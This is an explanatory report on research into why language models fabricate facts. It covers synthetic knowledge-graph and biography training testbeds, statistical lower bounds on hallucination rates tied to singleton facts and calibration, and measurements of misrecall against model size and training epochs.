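# Synthetic knowledge-graph and biography training as a test of why language models hallucinate

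## What the testbeds are and how a fabrication is counted

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The well-known ones gain most of their abilities from training on very large collections of text, mainly from the internet. They sometimes answer a factual question with a specific statement that is fluent, plausible and false, such as a wrong date of birth or a song that is not on the album. Researchers call this hallucination, but they also use the word for other failures, such as a summary that contradicts its source document. This report uses the narrower term *fabrication* for a specific answer that is false according to a known ground truth.

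Researchers can study why language models fabricate by training small models on facts that the researchers control completely. Some groups use a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Others write short biographies of fictional people. In both designs, the researchers have a searchable file of every fact the model could have learned, so they can check each answer against it.

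### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a chatbot names the wrong birthplace for a minor novelist. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) gives three possible causes. The birthplace may have been missing from the training data, the model may have seen it but not stored it, or the model may have learned the wrong town from an error in the training text. These causes would call for different remedies, but the user sees the same wrong answer in each case. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) puts missing facts and poorly learned facts into a single class, because in both cases no change made at the time of asking, such as rewording the prompt, corrects the answer.

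It is hard to estimate how many times a particular fact occurs in a modern training corpus, even with full access to the data, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the string "Buffalo Bills", which is likely to miss passages that call the American football team "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Adding those names to the search returns a lot of noise, since Buffalo is also a city. *LMEnt* instead labels every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia and trains models of up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text. The labels show when a given entity appeared in training, but they only approximate when a given fact did, because a passage can mention two entities without stating the relation between them.

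Training from scratch avoids the search. It starts the model's *weights*, or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at random values, so the model begins with no facts. Any correct answer it later gives comes from the experimenter's file, inference or luck. A false answer about a fact in the file is a *misrecall*, and a false answer about a fact or person that was never in the file is an *invention*. No error counts as a learned falsehood, because the file is the ground truth and contains no competing wrong answers. (A model that reproduces a wrong date from the file scores as correct.) Researchers who want to study learned falsehoods have to add them deliberately. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) did so with 1,000 fictional people whose biographies contradict each other and 1,000 whose biographies do not, although it used these texts to further train an existing model.

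### How a model learns and how it answers

A model handles text as *tokens*: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, the model makes this prediction at each position of a real text, and the *loss* measures how badly the prediction fits the token that actually follows. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the average loss is

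L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 nats, and a token that it gave 1 in 200 costs 5.3. After each batch of text the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss falls. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A model lowers its loss by giving high probability to what the training text contains, and for facts that follow no pattern this means storing them one by one.

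To answer a question, the program usually draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives three candidate cities probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely city.

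Temperature affects any count of fabrications because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Some probability on false statements is therefore normal for a generative model, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They reserve the word "hallucination" for a false statement that receives enough confidence to pass as a fact. Random sampling can produce false statements that don't meet this definition, because it will occasionally pick an unlikely wrong city even when the model strongly favours the right one.

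A low temperature removes many of these accidents. In the largest and longest-trained model of Hron and colleagues, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut fabrication on facts from the training data from about 5% to about 1.5%. They also drew 16 answers to each prompt to measure *precision*, the share of answers that are correct (one minus the fabrication rate), and *recall*, the share of the correct answers that appear at least once among the 16. Across their models, lowering the temperature raised precision but reduced recall. For an album with four songs, for example, a model at temperature 0 names the same song 16 times, so if that song is right, precision is 100% but recall is only 25%. Hron and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model can always reduce fabrication by making fewer claims.

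### Triples from a knowledge graph

A *triple* is a fact written as subject, predicate and object, such as (album, has track, song). Hron and colleagues took theirs from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of real facts. They can still track which facts a model was trained on, because it starts with random weights and cannot have learned any elsewhere. But real facts follow patterns, so a model can sometimes infer the object of a triple it was not trained on.

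To make training text from the graph, the team placed a special marker token before each subject, predicate and object, and joined the pieces into a string. The *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once, was 256 tokens. Triples are much shorter than that, so the team packed an average of about 20 into each window. The models trained on these strings with the ordinary next-token loss, applied to subjects and predicates as well as objects. Each triple appears once per *epoch*, a complete pass through the data, and always in the same form. In testing, the prompt is a subject and a predicate with their markers, and the model completes the object. The prompt exactly matches the beginning of a training string, so unfamiliar phrasing cannot cause a failure.

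Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the format makes learning easier in some ways and harder in others. The model doesn't have to learn grammar or recognise paraphrases, but learning one triple hardly helps it learn another unless the two share an item.

The team split the triples into training and held-out sets by subject, keeping all the objects of one subject and predicate in the same set. Otherwise, a model that had seen half the songs on an album might correctly name one of the others and be marked wrong. Age and date of birth pose a similar problem, because one follows from the other. The team also dropped every subject-predicate pair with more than 20 objects. This left 19,311 unseen triples, against about 6.5 million in the smallest training set, which the team describes as 1% of the data.

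Other groups use entirely invented triples. *Behemoth* (2026), a testbed for removing facts from trained models, represents them as numbers. For example, (125, 2, 48) means that subject 125 has value 48 for relation 2. Each subject has six relations, and the value for each is drawn at random from 400 possibilities. The data therefore contains no real-world regularities, but it also doesn't resemble ordinary text.

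### Biographies of invented people

A *synthetic biography* puts the random facts into English sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced the design with 100,000 imaginary people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted it to track what a model knows throughout training.

Zucchet and colleagues start with a population of about 64,000 people by default. Each person gets a first and a middle name from a list of 900 and a surname from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million combinations, and no two people share a full name. Each person also gets six attributes, drawn at random and independently of one another: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. In Allen-Zhu and Li's version, the city of work depended on the employer's headquarters. Zucchet and colleagues removed that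 link so that nobody could derive one fact from another.

The sentences come from templates with gaps for the name and the value, like "[name] is a native of [city]". The team used a large language model to help produce 25 templates for each attribute, and checked by hand that the person's name and the type of attribute always come before the value. A model with perfect knowledge could therefore predict the city with certainty when it reaches that gap, so the loss on the value tokens measures little besides knowledge of the person.

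For each person, the team trained on 20 of the 25 templates and held out the other 5 for testing, with a different selection for each person. The test uses sentence patterns that the model has seen with other people but never with this one, so it cannot succeed by reciting. Each time a person comes up in training, the program picks one of the 20 templates for each attribute and shuffles the six sentences, which gives 20⁶ × 6!, or about 46 billion, possible biographies per person. A default training run shows each person about 32 times (16,000 steps of 128 biographies, over 64,000 people), so an exact repeat almost never occurs. An *exposure* is one occurrence of a fact in training, which is a new wording in this design and an identical string in the knowledge-graph design.

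This variety affects whether a model can answer questions about the biographies it has memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one fixed biography per person, trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. Another part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7% in that condition. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was above 96.6%. The model trained on single biographies could reproduce them but usually could not use them to answer these questions. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the internal activations and found that varied wording led the model to store a person's attributes at the tokens of the name. Without varied wording, the information was spread across the other words of the biography, so a question that gave only the name did not retrieve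 it.

This can mislead anyone counting fabrications, because a wrong answer would look like a failure to store the fact when the fact was in the weights in a form that the question could not retrieve. Later testbeds have therefore kept varying the wording. The 2024 part of the *Physics of Language Models* series has 50 templates for each attribute. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) uses only five but draws and shuffles them afresh at every exposure. It also invents the cities, universities and employers, and in one version it mixes the biographies with ordinary web documents.

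### What a model without knowledge would score

To interpret a model's loss, Zucchet and colleagues compare it with the *no-knowledge baseline*, the loss of an ideal model that predicts from the overall distribution of attribute values, with no information about any individual. When K values are equally likely, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/K, so its loss is ln K nats.

The size of the pools is enough to work out the baseline. There are 800 cities, used twice, 200 universities, 100 majors and 500 companies. Years run from 1900 to 2100, and the program draws year, month and day separately, so impossible dates such as 31 February can occur. With 200 years this makes 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 dates. The average over the six attributes is

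(2 ln 800 + ln 200 + ln 100 + ln 500 + ln 74,400) / 6 ≈ 40.7 / 6 ≈ 6.8 nats.

That is about as hard as guessing among 880 equally likely options. The date accounts for more than a quarter of the total, and the major contributes the least. Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of a value before averaging over the six attributes, so their measured losses are directly comparable with this number.

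For people in the training set, a loss below the baseline of 6.8 shows that the model has learned something about individuals. For people it has never seen, the average loss can rise above the baseline but cannot fall below it, because a new name gives no information about the right values. The expected loss on an unseen person's attribute is ln K plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's), which is zero only if the model spreads its probability evenly.

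Suppose a model is given an unknown name and assigns 90% probability to one university, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other 199. The guess is right one time in 200, and the loss is then 0.1 nats. Otherwise, the true university had a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and the loss is 7.6 nats. The average loss is about 7.56 nats, against 5.3 for a model that gives all 200 universities equal probability. Loss above this baseline on unseen people is therefore a sign of overconfidence, which Zucchet and colleagues call hallucination.

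### Three ways of counting

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) uses a third measure, for statements that models generate without a prompt. The models train on a sample from a truth set, the collection of all statements that count as true. The hallucination rate is the share of generated statements outside the truth set, so a true statement that was missing from the training sample does not count as a hallucination.

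The study used two kinds of data. The first consists of real film facts from IMDb, each a row of six items (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). The models for this data were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. A typical error would be to name Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. The second is a set of 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes, which the study used to fine-tune existing models from the T5 and GPT-2 families rather than to train models from scratch.

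| Study | What the model does | What counts as a fabrication | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hron and colleagues | Completes the object after a subject and a predicate | A sampled object that does not occur with that subject and predicate in the training set | Misrecall; a parallel test on held-out subjects covers invention |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Assigns probabilities to the attribute values of people absent from training | Loss above the no-knowledge baseline | Invention |
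| Miao and Kearns | Writes whole statements freely | A statement outside the truth set | Misrecall and invention together |

These measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model has seen nothing about a certain person and gives each of the 200 universities a probability of 1 in 200. By the loss measure, it is doing as well as possible. Yet its sampled answers are false 199 times out of 200, because the training data contain no examples of *abstention*, such as "I don't know", that it could produce instead. If the model becomes 90% sure of one arbitrary university for each new name, the loss rises well above the baseline, but the sampled answers are still wrong 199 times out of 200. For randomly drawn facts about unseen people, then, the count of false answers stays at chance level whatever the model's confidence, and only the loss changes. A count on unseen subjects is more informative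 with Google's real facts, since the models can infer some of the objects.

In free generation, the prompt doesn't specify which fact the model should produce. If the model mostly produces the few statements it learned best, its hallucination rate will be low even if it would fail on most direct questions. Miao and Kearns therefore also report *inaccuracy*, the error rate when a prompt such as "[name]'s birthday is" calls for a particular fact. They warn that the two rates are not complements, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

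Studies also differ in how much of an answer has to be right. Zucchet and colleagues count an attribute as known only if the model predicts every token of the value correctly, while *What the Loss Curve Misses* requires only the first token to be correct. Checking the first token works when each value is a single word with its own token. But in the version with web text, several of the invented universities share a first token, so a model can be marked correct even if it goes on to name the wrong university.

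## What statistical theory predicts about fabrication rates

A measured fabrication rate is easier to interpret if we know the lowest rate possible. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a minimum rate for one kind of fact. This minimum depends mainly on how many facts appear only once in the training data, and it doesn't depend on the model's architecture or size. Anyone with a complete record of the training facts can count the ones that appear once.

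### Estimating what a sample leaves out

Suppose someone reads 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, each giving one person's birthday, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. The chance that the next sentence is about somebody new is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953.

This works because any sentence in the pile can be taken out and treated as the next one to arrive. The person in it is new to the other 999 sentences only if that person appears once in the whole pile. Doing this for each of the 1,000 sentences gives a new person 200 times.

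The estimate approximates the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that the sample does not contain. It works for any distribution if the draws are independent. Under the error bound that Kalai and Vempala use, the estimate has a 99% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass for a million examples, and a 99% chance of being within 7.3 points for 10,000. For a model's training data, the corresponding measure is the *singleton rate* (or monofact rate), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

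### From missing facts to a minimum rate

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The model then generates statements without a prompt.

The result applies to *arbitrary* facts, whose truth does not follow from any rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which nobody could work out without being told. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind 17 < 124,398 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong. Birthdays and the randomly drawn attributes in a synthetic biography are arbitrary in this sense.

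The argument also depends on *calibration*, which means that the probabilities a model assigns match how often the corresponding statements are true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this to text generation by requiring that the statements a model generates with the same probability have that probability, on average, in real text. A model can be calibrated without having learned any facts, for example by giving every possible statement the same probability.

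Now suppose the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of future text will then state facts that the training data did not contain, and a calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones greatly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. With at least 99% probability over the draw of facts and training data,

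fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. This version assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. The assumption fails if a model can spot patterns, such as people who eat the same lunch every day.

For lunches, the ratio of true to false statements is tiny. For birthdays it is 1 to 364, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound also sets no minimum fabrication rate for facts that usually appear several times, as Kalai and Vempala point out references to books and articles normally do. They suggest that the invented references chatbots are known for may instead come from limited model capacity.

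### Answering is at least as hard as judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". It compares generating an answer with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. In the judging test, half the items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are wrong answers picked uniformly at random.

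Any language model can take this test if one adds a cutoff. Let K be the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any prompt has. The model counts as judging an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/K, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V|/min|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates a wrong answer, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it misjudges. The term max|V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and min|E| is another name for K. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution.

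The proof treats the two ways to misjudge an item separately. If the model rates a wrong answer above the cutoff, that answer makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test for its prompt, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/K, at least twice as much. If the model rates a correct answer below the cutoff, the proof uses calibration, which requires the model to give responses below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The few valid ones can each receive at most 1/K, so the rest goes to wrong answers.

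The bound is nearly exact for a model that has no information about someone's birthday and must give a date. The model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the correct date, but that date makes up half the test, so its classification error rate is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%, for the dates it generates. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

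### The arbitrary-facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues apply this to prompts that each have one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. With at least 99% probability, any training algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, each a prompt with a response. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that occur exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. The second term has a 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sampling. The symbols err, min|E| and δ mean the same as before.

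For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With a million examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8 points. Subtracting both terms from 20% leaves a minimum of 7.7% before subtracting δ.

| Training examples | Sampling term | Minimum error rate before subtracting δ | Ceiling for the best known calibrated algorithm |
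|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None (the formula gives a negative number) | 32.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The simple version of the result, that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once in the training data, is a good approximation only for very large training sets. At that 20% rate, the result doesn't guarantee any errors when there are fewer than about 330,000 training examples.

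The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes an algorithm that nearly reaches the minimum error rate. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data. For all other prompts, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses uniformly. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves that this algorithm is calibrated at every cutoff, not only at 1/K. Requiring calibration at every cutoff would therefore not raise the minimum above this bound.

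This algorithm gets every singleton right and errs only on people who are missing from the training data. The singletons only help to estimate how often such people will come up. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for *inventions*. A real model may make additional errors by misrecalling facts it has seen.

The singleton rate is also a share of training examples, not of people. If 800,000 of a million birthday sentences are about 10,000 celebrities and the other 200,000 are each about a different private person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though about 95% of the people appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise applies only when users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask mostly about obscure people, the theorem does not give the error rate, but it is probably higher.

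### Why training keeps δ small

The minimum is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this, based on the ordinary next-token loss. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all responses above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the derivative of the average loss with respect to s has magnitude exactly δ at s = 1.

For example, suppose the model gives 60% of its probability to responses above the cutoff, but these make up only 50% of the training distribution. Then δ is 0.1, and the model could reduce its loss by slightly lowering the probabilities of those responses. Training should find this easy improvement if the model is flexible enough to make it. Both theory papers also reproduce a measurement by OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However,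 the measurement used multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from calibration in free generation.

A model with a large δ can avoid fabrication completely. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training distribution always supplies an answer, this model has a δ of 1, so the bound falls below zero. In the setting without prompts, a model that only repeats its training examples also makes no errors. Its δ equals the missing mass, which roughly cancels the singleton rate.

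A model with a large δ can still fabricate as often as a calibrated one. If a model assigns 90% probability to one arbitrary date for each person it doesn't know, δ on those people is about 0.9 and the guaranteed minimum fabrication rate drops to around 10%, yet the model is wrong as often as if it spread its guesses evenly over all the dates. Abstaining and reciting also weaken the guarantee by raising δ, but unlike overconfident guessing, they reduce the errors.

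### Fabrication without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether a model could avoid fabrication just by being uncalibrated. In their terms, a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Since the Kalai-Vempala framework assumes that all training data are true, a model that fabricates must also innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates almost always fabricates.

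Let K now stand for the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| for the number of statements missing from the training data. Two theorems hold whether or not the model is calibrated. First, if the model innovates at all, its fabrication rate is above zero with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. Second, let γ be any chosen risk of failure above K/|U|. Then with probability at least 1 − γ, false statements make up at least a fraction 1 − K/(γ|U|) of the probability the model gives to new statements. If K/|U| is 1 in 10,000 and γ is 1%, for example, then with at least 99% probability, at least 99% of the model's new output is false.

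Das and Srivastava assume only that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also have a bound under these two assumptions, but it weakens as the training set grows and becomes vacuous once n exceeds |U|/K − 1. If K/|U| is 1 in 10,000, this happens after 9,999 training examples. On its own, that bound therefore leaves open the possibility that enough data could eliminate fabrication. The Kalai-Vempala bound given earlier does not become vacuous as the training set grows, because of its extra assumption about expected frequencies, but it is vacuous if the allowed probability of failure is below 2K/|U|.

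Das and Srivastava do without the extra assumption, but their result is less precise. When they restate it in terms of missing mass, the guaranteed fabrication rate shrinks to about 1/(K + 1) of the missing mass, even for a calibrated model. With 10,000 true statements, that is too small to be a useful numerical prediction. The version based on innovation is more practical because anyone with the training data can measure how much of a model's output is new.

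Das and Srivastava tested this on n-gram models, which predict each item from the few items before it. On Miao and Kearns's synthetic biographies, every new statement the models produced was false. They say this was to be expected because the data have no structure from which a model could infer a true biography. In a second test, on 2,350 customer reviews, the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. But the judges assessed whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true.

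In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The link between novel statements and false ones is therefore strongest for randomly drawn attributes, and should be weaker for the real facts in Google's Knowledge Graph.

Some other formal work, such as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), treats hallucination as unavoidable. Das and Srivastava also cite a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that, like their own, does not require calibration. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is unavoidable in general. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's summary of their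 paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

This disagreement is partly about what "inevitable" means. Any model that uses softmax will sometimes produce a false statement, but Kalai and Vempala note that this could be extremely rare. Suzuki and colleagues, whom Das and Srivastava also cite, argue that hallucinations are inevitable in principle but that their probability can become negligible. For experiments that count fabrications, the useful results are those that predict a rate.

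### Predictions for frequency, size and repeated training

The clearest prediction is that a calibrated model whose answer rate matches that of its training data should fabricate more if more of the training examples contain facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns tested this by varying the share of such examples, called the singleton rate. The theorem sets no minimum for misrecall, so it doesn't predict whether a model will recall a fact better after fifty exposures than after two.

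The singleton rate is a property of the data, so a larger model trained on the same examples faces the same minimum. Size can matter through a different term, which Kalai and colleagues derive for poor models. Let opt be the lowest misjudgment rate that any model in a given family could achieve on the valid-or-not test. Then

err ≥ 2 · opt − max|V|/min|E| − δ.

One example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model cannot distinguish the prompts because both end in "out of". If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this error. Similarly, a larger model may have room for facts that a smaller one cannot store, so the poor-model term can fall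 with size. The poor-model and singleton terms are separate minimums for the same error rate, so they are not added together. Once the poor-model term is below the singleton term, making the model larger cannot lower the overall minimum.

Repeated epochs leave the singleton rate unchanged, because a second pass through the same data adds no new samples, but they can raise δ. The argument that training keeps δ small concerns the loss on fresh text from the training distribution. After many passes, a model can keep lowering its loss on the examples it has memorized while becoming overconfident about everything else. The guaranteed minimum fabrication rate then falls, but the theory does not predict whether the actual rate also falls.

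The main testbeds also depart from the theorem's sampling assumptions. In Zucchet and colleagues' default setup, each person appears about 32 times, so the singleton rate is practically zero. Their held-out test people are outside the training distribution, so the theorem does not cover them. Hron and colleagues include each triple exactly once per epoch, so counting triples would give a singleton rate of 100%. But they did not draw the triples independently, so that figure is not a valid estimate of missing mass. The low fabrication rate they found on training facts measures misrecall, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

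## Model size, repeated passes and detection in knowledge-graph training

The statistical theory doesn't predict how often models misrecall facts, so researchers have to measure it. Hron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained transformers of five sizes on samples of Google's Knowledge Graph and counted the false objects the models produced. They then trained other models to detect these errors. The counts are straightforward, but two of the team's main conclusions, about how large a model has to be to make few errors and how hard those errors are to detect, depend heavily on the choice of measure.

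### The training runs

The models ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, with intermediate sizes of about 25 million, 113 million and 403 million. These counts exclude the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The team trained on 1%, 10% or all of the available triples, and made fewer passes over the larger sets to limit computation.

| Share of the data | Triples | Epochs tried | Training steps |
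|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100, 200 | 2,600 to 520,000 |
| 10% | 65 million | 1, 2, 10, 20 | 26,000 to 520,000 |
| 100% | 556 million | 1, 2 | 260,000 to 520,000 |

Each point in the results is a single training run, so small differences between runs may be noise. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 4,000 steps, but one epoch on the 1% set lasted only 2,600. Unless the team shortened this warm-up, the one-epoch runs on that set ended before the learning rate reached its intended level, so some of the improvement between one epoch and ten may come from the training schedule rather than the extra exposures.

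### Misrecall falls with repetition but rises with data

On a fixed dataset, larger and longer-trained models misrecalled less. Models of every size needed 20 or more epochs to get close to their lowest misrecall rate, which meant seeing each string at least 20 times in identical form. Developers of web-trained models at the time typically made only one or a few passes over their text. Even after 200 epochs on the 1% set, the largest model gave a false object in about 5% of its answers at temperature 1. Whether a lack of storage space explains these errors depends on how many facts a model of that size can hold.

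With the same model size and number of epochs, misrecall and training loss were both higher on the larger 10% set than on the 1% set, even though training took ten times as much computation. This seems to reverse the usual scaling laws, in which loss falls as the amount of text grows. Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text repeats facts and phrasing, so more of it trains a model further on the same material, whereas every new triple is another fact to memorize.

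The two results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scaling laws for text normally describe how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Misrecall measures how much of the training data a model can reproduce, and here the larger training set was also a larger test. Someone who has to learn ten times as many phone numbers, reading each one the same number of times, will probably remember a smaller share of them.

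The loss also doesn't reliably show how often a model gives false answers. On the 1% set, the fabrication rate of the 113-million-parameter and 403-million-parameter models rose at some point in training without a matching rise in training loss, possibly because the loss averages over all the tokens in a triple, including the subject and predicate, while the fabrication rate depends only on the object.

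Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs less capacity to learn facts that follow from other facts. They trained transformers from scratch on symbolic triples of three tokens each. Some triples were arbitrary, and the others followed from them by rules, just as a person's father and the father's mother determine a grandmother. They then counted the false versions of the arbitrary triples to which the model gave at least as much probability as it gave the least likely true triple. The test is strict because one badly learned fact can raise the count a lot.

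Small and medium-sized models generally fabricated little only when derived facts made up a moderate share of the training data, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. At a fixed model size, raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 increased the number of fabrications, even though the number of training facts stayed the same. Learning the rules apparently competed with storing the arbitrary facts. Extra data can therefore make fabrication worse even when a model could in principle infer much of that data.

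Other follow-up studies have measured how many facts a model can store rather than how often it fabricates on a given dataset. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this number grows in proportion to model size, which is consistent with the rise in misrecall when Hron and colleagues gave the same model more triples. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a dataset as memorized only if the model's most likely answer is correct for every triple. A model's shape also matters, not just its parameter count. *Capacity Matters* (Changalidis and Härmä, 2025) trained models on triples from the medical database SNOMED and found that embedding width mattered most, while extra layers helped little and sometimes hurt.

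### Long training makes inventions more common

Every model in the main experiment fabricated on at least 50% of the held-out triples. The best models came close to 50%, which is far better than chance for facts such as names and dates. A model can often guess an object that takes only a few common values, but it cannot work out arbitrary facts such as an album's track list or a date of birth.

Training for 20 or more epochs reduced misrecall but eventually pushed the fabrication rate on unseen triples back up. The increase was larger at temperature 0, so unlucky sampling can't be the cause, and the models' most likely answers about unfamiliar subjects must have become worse. A synthetic-graph study, *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026), likewise found that hallucinations can emerge while the training loss is still falling.

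This makes it hard to choose a single best length of training. More epochs help if users ask only about facts in the training data, but if they also ask about other facts, the best stopping point is earlier and depends on the mix of questions. The held-out test may understate the problem for a deployed system, because users have more reason to trust a model on unfamiliar facts when it is very accurate on familiar ones.

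### Predicates with several correct objects

When a predicate has several correct objects, as with a paper that has several authors, a low temperature reduces recall. Recall also depends on the number of answers drawn, which was 16 per prompt.

If a model has perfectly learned an album with four songs and gives each a probability of 1/4, the chance that a particular song appears at least once in 16 answers at temperature 1 is 1 − (3/4)¹⁶, or 99%. For a subject with 20 correct objects, the most the team allowed, the chance falls to 1 − (19/20)¹⁶, or 56%, though the model has forgotten none of them. Even if all 16 answers were different, recall for 20 objects could not exceed 80%. At temperature 0, recall would be 5%.

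The lower misrecall rate, about 1.5% at temperature 0, may understate the share of triples that the model failed to learn, because one correct object is enough to make every answer to a prompt count as correct. A model that had stored only one song from each album would score perfectly. The 5% figure may instead overstate that share, since it includes answers that were wrong only because the program drew an unlikely token.

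### Does low misrecall need a model ten times larger?

Hron and colleagues conclude that keeping misrecall at or below 5% takes a model about ten times larger than the *compute-optimal* size, and thus about ten times as much computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train either a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss for that amount of computation. The team took its benchmark from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose result people usually summarize as 20 training tokens per parameter.

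One can check the claim from the published set-up. At about 20 triples per 256-token window, each triple takes about 13 tokens, so the 1% set's 6.5 million triples contain about 85 million tokens. Training for 20 epochs therefore uses about 1.7 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal model for that many tokens has about 85 million parameters, and the largest model in the study is 19 times that size. The claim is about right for 20 epochs, but the ratio depends heavily on the number of epochs.

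| Tokens counted for the 1% set | Total tokens | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size of the 1.61-billion model relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens only | 85 million | 4.2 million | 380 times |
| All tokens, 20 epochs | 1.7 billion | 85 million | 19 times |
| All tokens, 100 epochs | 8.5 billion | 420 million | 3.8 times |
| All tokens, 200 epochs | 17 billion | 850 million | 1.9 times |

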